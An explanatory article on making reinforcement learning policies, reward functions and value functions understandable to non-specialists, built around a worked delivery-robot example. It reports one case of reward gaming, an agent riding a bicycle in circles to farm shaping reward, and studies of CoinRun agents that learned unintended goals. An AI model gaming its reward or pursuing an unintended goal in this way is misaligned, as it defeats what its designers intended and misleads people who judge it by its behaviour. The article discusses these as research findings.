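# Explaining policies, reward functions and value functions to non-specialists

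## Policy, reward function and value function in one small example

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that higher scores become more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto traces the name to experiments on animal learning, where a reinforcement is an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat a response in the same situation. Engineers have used the method to build many systems, including backgammon programs and robot controllers.

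A reinforcement learning system can be described by three mathematical objects. The policy is what the system does in each situation, the reward function is what it scores points for, and the value function is how many points it can expect from its current situation. A ward nurse, a warehouse manager or a pedestrian who shares the pavement with a robot may need to understand any of these. Most such people are non-specialists, meaning they have no training in machine learning, though they may be experts in the field where the system works. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that addresses this problem, using methods that build on a small set of definitions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from the field.

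### The terms

The agent is the system that observes a situation, acts, and learns from reward. Everything outside it is the environment, which includes more than most people would guess. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, counts a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. So the agent is only the robot's decision-making program, and the robot's body is part of the environment.

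At each time step, the agent receives a state, s, which is the information it has about its current situation, such as a list of sensor readings. It then chooses an action, a, from those available in that state. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. The mathematics relies on the Markov property, the assumption that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. If a floor is wet on some days and the state doesn't include that information, the agent cannot act differently on wet days.

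The policy, π, is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every state. In symbols, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it is in state s. A policy that always gives the same action in the same state has a shorter form:

π(s) = a

The reward function, R, is the rule that gives a score to each step the agent takes:

R(s, a) = r

When an action's outcome depends on chance, the reward r can also depend on the state that follows. The reward is always a single number, so designers who care about both speed and damage have to combine the two. Barto mentions a weighted sum as one way to do this.

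The return, G, is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counted less where a discount factor, γ, is in use. If r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ for the one after, and so on, then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and close to 1 distant rewards count almost in full. Its main purpose is to keep the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 10 with γ = 0.9. In tasks that always end, designers can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

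The value function, V, gives the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy:

V(s) = E[ G, starting in s and following π ]

The Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ G, starting in s, taking a, then following π ]

The letter E stands for "expected" in the statistical sense, an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The expected roll of a die is 3.5, even though no single roll can give that number. These definitions imply that a Q-value equals the reward for the next step plus the (discounted) value of the state the agent lands in, averaged over where it might land. This relation, a type of Bellman equation, makes it possible to find a Q-value without adding up whole journeys.

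During training, the agent uses the rewards it collects to correct its value estimates, and uses those estimates to shift its policy towards actions expected to bring a higher return. The new policy leads to different returns, so the agent has to correct its estimates again.

Some methods don't use a value function. Barto describes direct policy search, which tries whole policies, measures how much reward each one earns, and adjusts the policy using only those measurements. An agent built this way has no value function to explain unless someone estimates one for that purpose.

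### A delivery robot at a junction

This is an invented example with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A delivery robot stands at a junction, J, with a parcel. It loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for delivering the parcel, and loses 20 if it falls, which ends the run. Future rewards are not discounted. The state is just the robot's position.

From J, the robot can reach the goal by a long route of four steps, through L1, L2 and L3, or a short route of two steps, through E. The long route has no risks, but E is beside an open stairwell, and the robot has a 10% chance of falling in on the step from E to the goal.

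The easiest way to find the values is to start at the goal and work backwards. From L3 one step remains, which costs 1 and earns 10, so V(L3) = 9. From L2 the robot pays 1 and arrives at L3, so V(L2) = −1 + 9 = 8. In the same way V(L1) = −1 + 8 = 7. The long route from J costs one more step:

Q(J, long) = −4 + 10 = 6

At E the robot has two actions, going ahead and turning into the stairwell. No sensible robot would choose the stairwell, but it is a possible action and so it has a Q-value: −1 for the step and −20 for the fall, which makes −21. Going ahead costs 1, earns 10 with a probability of 90% and costs 20 with a probability of 10%:

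Q(E, ahead) = −1 + 9 − 2 = 6

The short route from J costs one more step than that:

Q(J, short) = −2 + 9 − 2 = 5

Six is more than five, so the robot goes the long way. With so few states, all three objects fit in one table.

| State | Policy: action | Reward for that step | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | long | −1 | 6 |
| L1 | ahead | −1 | 7 |
| L2 | ahead | −1 | 8 |
| L3 | ahead | −1 + 10 = 9 | 9 |
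| E | ahead | 9 (90% of the time) or −21 (10%) | 6 |

The robot never goes to E while it follows this policy, but the table still has a row for E. A policy and a value function cover every state, including those the robot would reach only if somebody put it there.

On the short route, a run scores 8 if the robot doesn't fall and −22 if it does. The robot falls in one run out of ten, so the average score is 5, although no single run scores 5. The long route scores 6 every time. The short route therefore does better in nine runs out of ten, and someone who has watched a few robots pass the stairwell safely could reasonably think the detour silly.

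The value of J also depends on the policy. It is 6 because this robot goes the long way. In the same building with the same rewards, V(J) would be 5 for a robot that always took the short route and 5.5 for one that tossed a coin at the junction.

Discounting can change the robot's route even when the rewards stay the same. With γ = 0.9, the reward for delivery shrinks more on the long route because it comes later. The long route is then worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 6.56, or about 3.85, and the short one −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, so the robot would go past the stairwell. It switches routes at a discount factor of about 0.94.

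### What a person can learn from each object

Suppose a caretaker wants to know which way the robot will turn at J, perhaps to keep the corridor clear. The policy gives the direction, which is all the caretaker needs. But it doesn't include the reason for the choice. The row "J: long" would be the same if the designers had barred the robot from the short route.

The building's safety officer might ask instead what the robot earns and loses points for. That is the reward function. The robot loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for a delivery and loses 20 for a fall. The reward function doesn't specify a route, and nobody could work out from it alone that the robot takes the long one, because that also depends on the layout and the 10% risk of a fall. If the caretaker puts up a barrier that halves the risk to 5%, the short route becomes worth −2 + 9.5 − 1 = 6.5, and a robot that learns of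 the change will switch to it. The policy and some of the values will then have changed, even though the reward function is still the same.

A dispatcher who wants to know how well a delivery is likely to go from here needs the value function, which measures the average total reward still to come rather than the reward for a single step. Along the long route, the values rise from 6 to 9 even though the robot loses a point on each of the first three steps, because every step brings the delivery closer. But since a value is an average, it doesn't show differences in risk. J and E both have a value of 6, although at J the robot has a safe four-step trip ahead, and at E it is one step from the goal with a one-in-ten chance of ending up at the bottom of a stairwell.

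### Where the numbers come from in training

The derivation above used the 10% chance of a fall. A robot in training usually doesn't know this chance and has to estimate values from experience. The simplest method, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains, is to average the returns that followed each action in each state. Ten trips on the short route with one fall give an average of (9 × 8 − 22) / 10 = 5, which is the correct value. But about 35% of the time, ten trips include no falls, and the average is 8. A robot that stopped learning at that point would take the short route based on a badly wrong estimate.

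Q-learning, a widely known method, corrects its estimates after every step. Saulières gives the rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α( r + γ · highest Q-value in the next state − Q(s, a) )

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the new one calculated from the last step, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap to close. In this example α is 0.1, and the lucky robot's estimates are 9 for going ahead from E and 8 for the short route from J. On its next trip the robot falls. It receives −21 for that step and nothing afterwards, so the gap is 30 and the estimate at E drops by a tenth of that, from 9 to 6. The estimate at J doesn't change until the next time the robot sets off on the short route, when it drops from 8 to 7.7. It takes many more trips to fall to near 5.

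The agent has to make those trips, so during training it sometimes takes actions that look worse on its current estimates. Researchers call this exploration. In the simplest version, the agent picks a random action some small fraction of the time, so someone watching a robot in training may see it act against its own best estimates.

### From tables to neural networks

A table can hold five states, but most real tasks have too many states to fit in one. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, and Sutton and Barto estimated that the fastest computers of the time would need thousands of years to solve for the exact values. The problem is even harder for a robot with a camera, because its states are images and nobody could list them all.

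Real systems therefore replace the table with a neural network, a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network takes in the state as a list of numbers and outputs a value, a Q-value for each action, or the odds of each action, depending on which object it replaces. Training nudges the parameters much as the rule above nudges a table entry. Unlike a change to one table entry, a change to the parameters alters the output for many states at once. The network can thus give answers for states that never came up in training, though those answers may be poor. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro trained by reinforcement learning, played with exceptional skill, but *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of all positions, ones that never come up against expert players. Once the delivery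 robot had settled on the long route, E would be a state of that kind.

*π*0.6* (2025) describes a robot system with a value function close to the one worked out here. Its model turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At the end of each attempt, a person or a check labels it a success or a failure. A separate network learns to predict minus the number of steps left until success, with a large negative number for attempts that fail. On that scale, L1 would have a value of −3, L2 −2 and L3 −1. Because some tasks take far longer than others, the developers then rescale the values by the maximum length of each task. The same value can therefore stand for different numbers of steps in different tasks. The network is built around a model with 670 million parameters. Finding the value of a state requires running the network on that state, because none of the parameters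 is itself the value of a particular state.

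## Why the three are hard to explain, and which one to explain

The delivery robot's policy, rewards and values fit in one table, and a patient reader can check every number in it. A caretaker who did so might still not see why the robot walks twice as far as it needs to. Real systems are harder to explain because they are much bigger and use a neural network instead of a table. But each of the three objects also has difficulties unrelated to size, which appear even in a building with five positions.

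### The policy

Most policies cover more states than anyone could read through. Looking up every backgammon position, at one per second, would take about three trillion years. An explanation therefore has to leave out nearly all of the policy, and it is hard to know what to keep. A random sample of the delivery robot's working days would show it on the long route every time and include nothing about E, the position beside the stairwell, where the safety officer probably most wants to know what the robot would do.

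The reason for an action also tends to lie in later steps. When a program sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased, everything relevant to its answer is in the picture. The robot, by contrast, faces no danger at junction J itself. It turns away from the short route because of a fall that could happen two steps later, in a part of the building it never enters.

The policy contains no record of such reasons. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) discusses a robot much like this one, which loses points near some stairs and learns to go another way. The paper points out that after training, the policy contains nothing to build an explanation from, except that some actions have a lower expected return than others. The delivery robot's falls and safe trips have likewise all been combined into two Q-values.

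### The value function

A value is only meaningful when compared with other values from the same agent. The value of J is 6 points, which can't be read as minutes, euros or percentages. If the designers had multiplied every reward by 100, the robot would behave exactly the same, but the value of J would be 600.

It is also a forecast that depends on what the agent does next. The value of E is 6 on the assumption that the robot goes ahead. If the dispatcher stops the robot there and sends somebody to fetch the parcel, the 6 no longer applies. This dependence can also make a low value hard to interpret, because it may come from a poor policy, such as tossing a coin at the junction, rather than a problem in the building.

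Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested whether such numbers help people. They recruited 81 participants online and showed them an agent that had to reach a green square on a small grid. Some of the coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, but the participants didn't know which. After seeing the agent's choice, they predicted whether it would go up or down on the next grid. They did this twice. As an explanation, one group saw the average Q-values along the two paths, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. Another saw a heatmap that coloured each position by its value. A third saw only what the agent had done.

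Of the people who saw Q-values, 67% got both predictions right, compared with 63% of those who saw the heatmap and 55% of those who saw no explanation. With about 20 people in each group, these gaps amount to one to three people, too few to show that the numbers helped. In each of the two groups that saw numbers, more than a third of people wrote that the explanation wasn't useful. A fourth group read sentences about which objects the agent was avoiding, and 86% of them got both predictions right. That was significantly better than no explanation, but the study was too small to show whether it was also better than the Q-values or the heatmap.

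### The reward function

The delivery robot's reward function is three numbers long, and anyone can read it. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider showing people the whole reward function, meaning every feature it scores and the weight on each. They call this perhaps the most direct and complete approach, but warn that there may be too many features to think about at once, or that the features may mean nothing to a person, as often happens with neural networks. They add that even people who understand every feature and weight may be unable to turn them into a plan. The paper proposes an experiment but doesn't report one, so this last point is an argument rather than a finding, though the robot example shows why it is plausible.

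Getting from the three numbers to the long route requires the backward calculation, and intuition is a poor substitute. Suppose the designers raise the penalty for each step from 1 to 2 because deliveries are too slow. The long route is now worth −8 + 10 = 2, and the short one −4 + 9 − 2 = 3. The robot switches to the short route, which passes an open stairwell, even though the designers didn't change the penalty for falling.

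### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Working backwards from what the robot does to what it earns points for quickly leads to mistakes, even though people make this kind of inference about each other all the time.

Someone who sees the robot avoid the stairwell might conclude that a fall costs it a great deal. Call the penalty P. The long route is worth 6 whatever P is, because the robot cannot fall there. The short route is worth

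−2 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × P = 7 − 0.1P

This is less than 6 whenever P is more than 10. A robot that loses 11 points for a fall takes the same route as one that loses 1,000. The two robots' values differ only at E, where neither goes, so even someone who could see a robot's values as it walks could not tell which of the two it was.

The delivery reward and the step cost are just as uncertain. If D is the reward for a delivery and c is the cost of a step, the robot takes the long route whenever

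D + P > 20c

The observer can learn only that inequality, even if they know the exact risk of a fall and assume the robot makes no mistakes. The inequality would also hold for a robot that earned nothing for a delivery and lost 30 points for a fall. That robot would carry parcels to the goal by the safe route every day, and an observer would naturally think it earned points for delivering them.

Observing behaviour in more varied situations helps narrow down the reward function. When the barrier halves the risk of a fall to 5%, a robot that loses 20 points for falling switches to the short route, but one that loses 1,000 doesn't. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites two studies in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity.

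But some ambiguity remains even then. Suppose the designers give each position a number, called its potential: 2 at L1, 4 at L2, 6 at L3 and 0 everywhere else. On every step, they add the potential of the position the robot enters and subtract the potential of the one it leaves.

| Step | Old reward | Added | New reward | Old value at start of step | New value at start of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
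| J to L1 | −1 | +2 | +1 | 6 | 6 |
| L1 to L2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | 7 | 5 |
| L2 to L3 | −1 | +2 | +1 | 8 | 4 |
| L3 to goal | +9 | −6 | +3 | 9 | 3 |

The new rewards seem to encourage walking, so a safety officer who read them might worry that the robot would take detours to collect more. But the long route is still worth 6 and the short route 5, so the robot makes the same choice. The values have changed even more than the rewards. They used to rise from 6 to 9 as the delivery came closer, and now they fall from 6 to 3. A dispatcher who had learned to read a rising value as a good sign would have to learn the opposite, even though the robot behaves the same way.

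Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this always works. Let Φ(s) be any function that gives a number to each state, and let s′ be the state that follows s. Change the reward function to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Then R and R′ have the same optimal policies, meaning the policies with the highest expected return. Researchers call this change to the reward potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the potential of the final state has to be 0.

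The proof rests on cancellation. Whatever the robot gains on entering a position it pays back on leaving, so over a whole run only the potential of the starting state is left. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, derive the result for Q-values:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The potential depends on the state, not the action, so every action available in a state loses the same amount and the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the equation holds for any policy, so shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies.

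Taking the extra points back is essential. If the designers gave the robot 3 extra points for stepping from J to L1 and never took them back, a robot that could turn round would gain 2 points on the way out and lose 1 on the way back. It could earn points forever without delivering anything. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

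Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from multiplying the rewards by a positive number and similar rescalings, shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further knowledge of the environment. By contrast, changing the fall penalty from 20 to 1,000 leaves the best policy the same when the risk of falling is 10% but alters it when the risk is 5%. The course notes *Reward Shaping* explain that this half of the proof depends on an assumption about how states follow one another, and that Jenner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions in 2022. A later paper, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

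It is therefore unsafe to interpret rewards one at a time. A bonus for walking, for example, may have no effect on behaviour, and the reader can only tell by looking at the rewards together. The same freedom also makes it possible to rewrite a confusing reward function in a simpler form.

### A reward function doesn't settle what the agent learns

All of this assumed that the robot had learned the best policy for its rewards. Real agents may learn something else, even when the reward function is short and correct.

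In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

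In training, getting the coin and running to the right had always earned the same points, so the rewards did not favour learning one over the other. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it were being rewarded for something different. They compare it to inferring a reward function from behaviour, since in both cases several reward functions fit everything that has happened so far.

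When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the basic result and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere if the coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of each training level. Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the reward functions.

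The failure is easy to miss. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained in the original way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that kept moving right, sometimes with a jump, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its way. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come just from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Someone who saw only the agent's score could think it was looking for coins and wasn't very good at it.

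The value function would not have helped either. Langosco and colleagues trained an actor, which is the policy, together with a critic, which estimates the values. They checked the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its values were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so a person who relied on it would have expected the agent to stop there. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

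The reward function gave reward for reaching the coin, the value function assigned high value to the wall, and the policy went right. These were small agents in simple games, and the researchers chose changes that would make the three differ. All three gave the same prediction as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level, but people most often want an explanation when something has changed.

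### How people explain behaviour

Non-specialists already have a way of explaining what others do, and they will apply it to a machine whether or not anyone gives them a better one. Böhm and Pfister (2015), in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, proposed a model of these explanations with seven kinds of cause: goals, lasting dispositions such as character or skill, temporary states such as emotions, intentional actions, outcomes, events outside a person's control, and features of the thing the behaviour is aimed at, such as the difficulty of an exam. People first classify the behaviour and then look for a matching kind of cause. They explain an intentional action by a goal, but may explain an outcome, such as failing an exam, by an action, a disposition or bad luck.

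In Böhm and Pfister's first experiment, 50 psychology students gave one spontaneous explanation for each of 20 short descriptions, such as a man carrying an old lady's bag to her home. The students almost never mentioned goals except when explaining actions, which fits the model. But even for actions, only 28 of the 184 explanations that the raters could classify named a goal, while 60 named a temporary state and 38 a disposition. Böhm and Pfister argue that states and dispositions are causes further back in the chain, so this doesn't contradict the model. The results most clearly support the idea that people look for causes inside the person, since goals, states and dispositions together make up about two thirds of these explanations. In a second experiment, explanations that fitted the model came faster and more often than those that didn't.

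People seem to treat robots in much the same way. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, showed 90 students pictures of either a person or a humanoid robot in a kitchen, mopping the floor or burning a cake. The students judged how intentional each behaviour was and how plausible they found the seven kinds of cause. Their judgements were largely similar for the person and the robot, but differed systematically on how well goals and dispositions explained the behaviour. The robot was humanlike and appeared only in still pictures, so people might judge a box-shaped robot on wheels differently.

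The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of thinking the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. His example is a chess computer, which is too complicated for even its designers to predict from the program. An opponent does better to look for the best move and expect the computer to play it. Likewise, anyone who assumes that the delivery robot is trying to deliver parcels without falling can predict the long route without any arithmetic. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) notes that explainable AI mostly traces how an input leads to an output, and suggests that explanations in terms of purpose may work better for people who already think of a machine as having purposes.

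The stance misleads when we attribute the wrong goal to an agent, and a wrong goal can fit the agent's behaviour for a long time. Anyone who watched the CoinRun agents in training would have said they wanted the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Watching it in training could not have shown whether the colour or the shape mattered.

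Dispositions cause a different problem, because people tend to stop looking for causes once they reach one. In Böhm and Pfister's model, a disposition ends the search. People also use dispositions more when explaining what others do: students who imagined observing a behaviour gave 99 dispositional explanations, and those who imagined doing it themselves gave 47. A caretaker who decides that the delivery robot is cautious has an explanation that fits every trip so far, but it wouldn't lead the caretaker to expect the robot to start walking past the stairwell once someone installs the barrier.

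People also assume that anything with a goal has common sense. A person who goes out of their way to avoid a stairwell will also be careful on a wet floor, but the robot can't be, because its state contains only its position.

It can still be reasonable to explain an agent by its goals, but someone should first change the conditions and check that the agent still acts as those goals predict.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on explanation, reports that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than something else they had in mind. They expect one or two causes, not a complete list, and find a cause more satisfying than a probability. For the caretaker, "it could fall down the stairwell if it went the short way" is a better answer than "6 is more than 5", although both are true.

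### How much to tell

Todd Kulesza and colleagues set out four principles for explanations in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). They wrote for people who correct a program that sorts text, but the principles apply just as well here. An explanation should be iterative, so people can learn a little at a time as they use the system. It should be sound, meaning everything in it is true of the system, and complete, meaning it covers everything that affects the system's behavior. It should also not overwhelm the reader.

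It is hard to be complete without overwhelming people. Here are three explanations of the delivery robot's detour:

- The robot avoids the stairwell.
- The robot avoids the stairwell because it has a 10% chance of falling in. If the chance were below about 7%, it would take the short way.
- The robot loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for a delivery and loses 20 for a fall, doesn't discount future points, and takes whichever route has the higher expected total, which is 6 for the long one and 5 for the short one.

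A caretaker can remember the shortest version but can't use it to predict what will happen when the barrier goes up. The middle version covers that case but adds two numbers. The longest covers every change to the rewards or the risk, but only for a reader who is willing to redo the calculation. These trade-offs arise even though the robot has only five positions and three kinds of reward. When there are too many features to consider together, Sanneman and Shah suggest showing only the most important ones or combining several into one, though either choice makes the explanation less complete.

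Explaining iteratively eases the conflict, because the caretaker can start with the short version and ask for the next one when the barrier arrives. Soundness is less flexible, because a false explanation can do harm before anyone asks a second question. For example, "The robot never goes near the stairs" is as short as the first version and easier to picture, but it is false and could get somebody hurt.

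### Choosing what to explain

An explanation only has to be complete enough for the question somebody is asking, and Sanneman and Shah note that people in different roles need different information. The first step is therefore to write down who is asking and what they want to know, in their own words, before choosing a method.

The table below applies this to four kinds of people: an operator who works alongside the delivery robot, a clinician who uses a system that recommends drug doses, an affected person who has been hurt in a collision with the robot, and an auditor who has to approve one of these systems for use.

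| Who asks | Question | Object | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What will it do in situations I haven't seen yet? | Policy | A policy summary, which is a small set of clips or situations chosen to show how the agent behaves |
| Operator | Is this delivery going well? | Value function | The forecast in a familiar unit, such as minutes left or the chance of success |
| Clinician | Why this dose and not the one I would have given? | Q-values of the two doses | A contrastive explanation, which compares the two choices by their likely consequences |
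| Clinician | Did it take the kidney results into account? | Policy | A test of whether the recommendation changes when the results change |
| Affected person | How did it come to run into me? | Policy, over the steps before the collision | An account of what the agent detected and did at each step, and where another action would have prevented the collision |
| Auditor | What did the developers train it to do? | Reward function | The full list of what earns and loses points, with examples of the behaviour that results |
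| Auditor | Is there any situation in which it does something forbidden? | Policy | A search for such situations, or a simpler set of rules that imitates the policy, with a measure of how often the two agree |

The same person may need different objects explained at different times. People also often answer a question about one object by describing another. An auditor who asks what a system will do and receives its reward function learns what the developers wanted, which may not be what the system does. The CoinRun agents had a good reward function and still learned unintended behavior. Similarly, a clinician who asks about one dose may receive a general description of the system that is accurate but doesn't cover this patient.

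Researchers call an explanation of a single choice local and an explanation of the whole policy global. Saulières sorts the research by what each method explains and counts 176 works on the policy, 90 on a single action and 13 on a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that this imbalance comes from research on classifiers, programs that put each input into a category, because they make one decision at a time and have no sequence to explain. Someone who wants to know how a robot came to run into them is asking about a sequence, the kind of explanation the research has least to offer on. The scheme has no category for explaining reward functions or value functions, and methods that use them do so to explain an action or a policy. Most methods, whatever they explain, have never been tested in a user study.

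## Explaining a reward function that someone wrote

An auditor who asks what the developers trained a system to do needs an explanation of its reward function. The function is easiest to explain when a person wrote it by hand, because it then usually consists of a list of features, such as steps and falls, each with a weight, which is the number of points it adds or subtracts. Sanneman and Shah classify the ways of explaining such functions, some of which describe the features and weights, while others show behaviour that the function produces. They expect descriptions to work best when there are only a few features and each one means something to the reader, and behaviour to work best when the features are hard to interpret or hard to turn into a plan.

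### Describing the features and weights

The simplest option is to show every feature with its weight. When the list is as short as the delivery robot's, the main difficulty is working out a route from the weights, and it helps to turn them into exchange rates between features. If the robot falls, it loses 20 points plus the 10 it would have earned for the delivery, or 30 in total. A 10% risk of a fall is therefore as bad as losing 3 points, or taking three extra steps. So the robot will take a detour around the stairwell if the detour adds fewer than three steps, and the long route adds two. If a barrier halves the risk, the limit drops to one and a half steps and the detour is no longer worthwhile. A caretaker can use this rule without working out the value of any position.

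A reward function with thirty features needs something shorter, and one option is to show only the most important ones. This requires a way of ranking them. Sanneman and Shah planned to adapt a method from research on classifiers, which picks the most useful features for a fixed amount of space. The danger is that a feature which seems too minor or too obvious to mention may still affect the choice. The delivery robot shows how easily this happens:

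- Without the step cost, a reader would expect the robot to avoid the stairwell however long the detour.
- Without the fall penalty, the short route comes out at 7 and the long one at 6, so a reader would expect the robot to walk past the stairwell.
- Without the delivery reward, both routes come out at −4, and a reader would expect the robot to have no preference.

An explanation of the detour has to mention the delivery reward, because a robot that falls also loses that reward, and without this added loss the detour isn't worth making. Many people would leave it out, since everybody knows that a delivery robot delivers things.

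Another option is to combine features into broader concepts, which Sanneman and Shah call abstractions. Somebody has to choose the concepts, ideally ones that the audience already uses. Sanneman and Shah suggest fixing the concepts in advance and then using regression to find the concept weights that best reproduce the original rewards. The delivery robot's features can simply be added up, with steps and deliveries together measuring service and falls measuring safety.

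| Route | Service | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Short | 7 | −2 | 5 |

The short route is one point better for service and two points worse for safety. Most people would find that easier to remember than three weights and a risk, but it hides the trade-offs inside each group. When the designers double the step cost, the safety column stays the same, but service falls to 2 on the long route and 5 on the short one, and the robot switches to the short route, past the stairwell. A safety officer who checked only the safety column would miss the change.

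### Showing the behaviour that results

A demonstration shows people the behaviour a reward function leads to, so they don't have to learn its features or weights. Someone first has to find the best behaviour for that reward function, usually by training an agent. Sanneman and Shah planned to show people the best and worst behaviour side by side. For the delivery robot, the best route runs through L1, L2 and L3, and the worst goes to E and turns into the stairwell. Anyone who watched both would learn that falling is bad but not how bad, because the same two routes would be best and worst for any fall penalty above 10.

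Adding the scores makes demonstrations much more informative. Suppose the caretaker sees three runs of the delivery robot: the long route, which scores 6, the short route without a fall, which scores 8, and the short route with a fall, which scores −22. The long route takes two more steps than the short one and scores 2 points less, so each step loses 1 point. The long route has four steps, so a delivery is worth 10. The failed run has two steps, so the fall takes away 20. Few people would do this algebra, but they can still see that one failed run wipes out the points from more than three deliveries by the long route. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) applies a similar idea to reward functions learned from people, pairing each path with an alternative and showing the reward for both. Wehner tested it on a statistical model that stood in for a human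 reader, so it is unclear how much it would help a person.

If an agent faces too many situations to cover in a few complete runs, Sanneman and Shah suggest a policy summary, which shows short extracts from selected situations. Their last option is reward decomposition, which shows how much each reward term contributes to an action's expected score.

### What people understood, and how hard they had to work

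*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of ways to explain reward functions, using functions of differing complexity. The experiments measured people's understanding of the reward function and their workload, meaning the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available. As the number of features in the reward function grew, people understood less and their workload rose.

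Showing the reward function directly was effective at every level of complexity. This is somewhat surprising, because Sanneman and Shah had warned a year earlier that people might be unable to handle many features at once. However, participants had a higher workload when explanations contained all or nearly all of the reward information. Grouping features led to better understanding than any other option except showing the function directly. For complex reward functions, grouping was also associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

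Sanneman and Shah had also predicted that demonstrations and other displays of behaviour would work better than descriptions in complex settings. The results suggest the opposite, at least when the complexity comes from the number of features, since the two most successful options both describe features. For a reward function as short as the delivery robot's, it makes sense to show everything. For a long one, the groups are a better starting point, especially for someone who is also doing other work, with the full list available on request.

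### Choosing the groups by calculation

People made the groups in that experiment by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, let a program choose them. The information bottleneck is a mathematical method for simplifying a description while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. Here the description, X, is the situation the agent is in, the thing to predict, Y, is the reward, and Z is the group that the program puts the situation into. The program looks for the groups that maximise

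I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The first term is how much the group reveals about the reward. The second, which the paper calls complexity, is how much detail about the situation the reader has to take in. β sets how heavily that detail counts against a grouping, so a higher β produces fewer, broader groups.

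Suppose the delivery robot moves to a larger building, where the penalty for each step is 1 point in the lobby, 1.2 in the corridor, 2.8 in the kitchen and 3 in the workshop. The lobby and workshop are on the ground floor, and the other two are upstairs. The comparison of possible explanations below assumes the robot spends equal time in all four. The error is the average squared difference between the true penalty and the penalty a reader would predict from the explanation.

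| Explanation | Complexity in bits | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A step costs about 2 points everywhere | 0 | 0.82 |
| Average cost on each floor (2 on both) | 1 | 0.82 |
| About 1.1 in the lobby and corridor, 2.9 in the kitchen and workshop | 1 | 0.01 |
| A separate cost for each room | 2 | 0 |

Grouping the rooms by cost removes almost all the error with half the detail of the full list, while grouping them by floor takes as much detail as grouping by cost but doesn't reduce the error. A good explanation therefore depends on which rooms are grouped together as well as on the number of groups.

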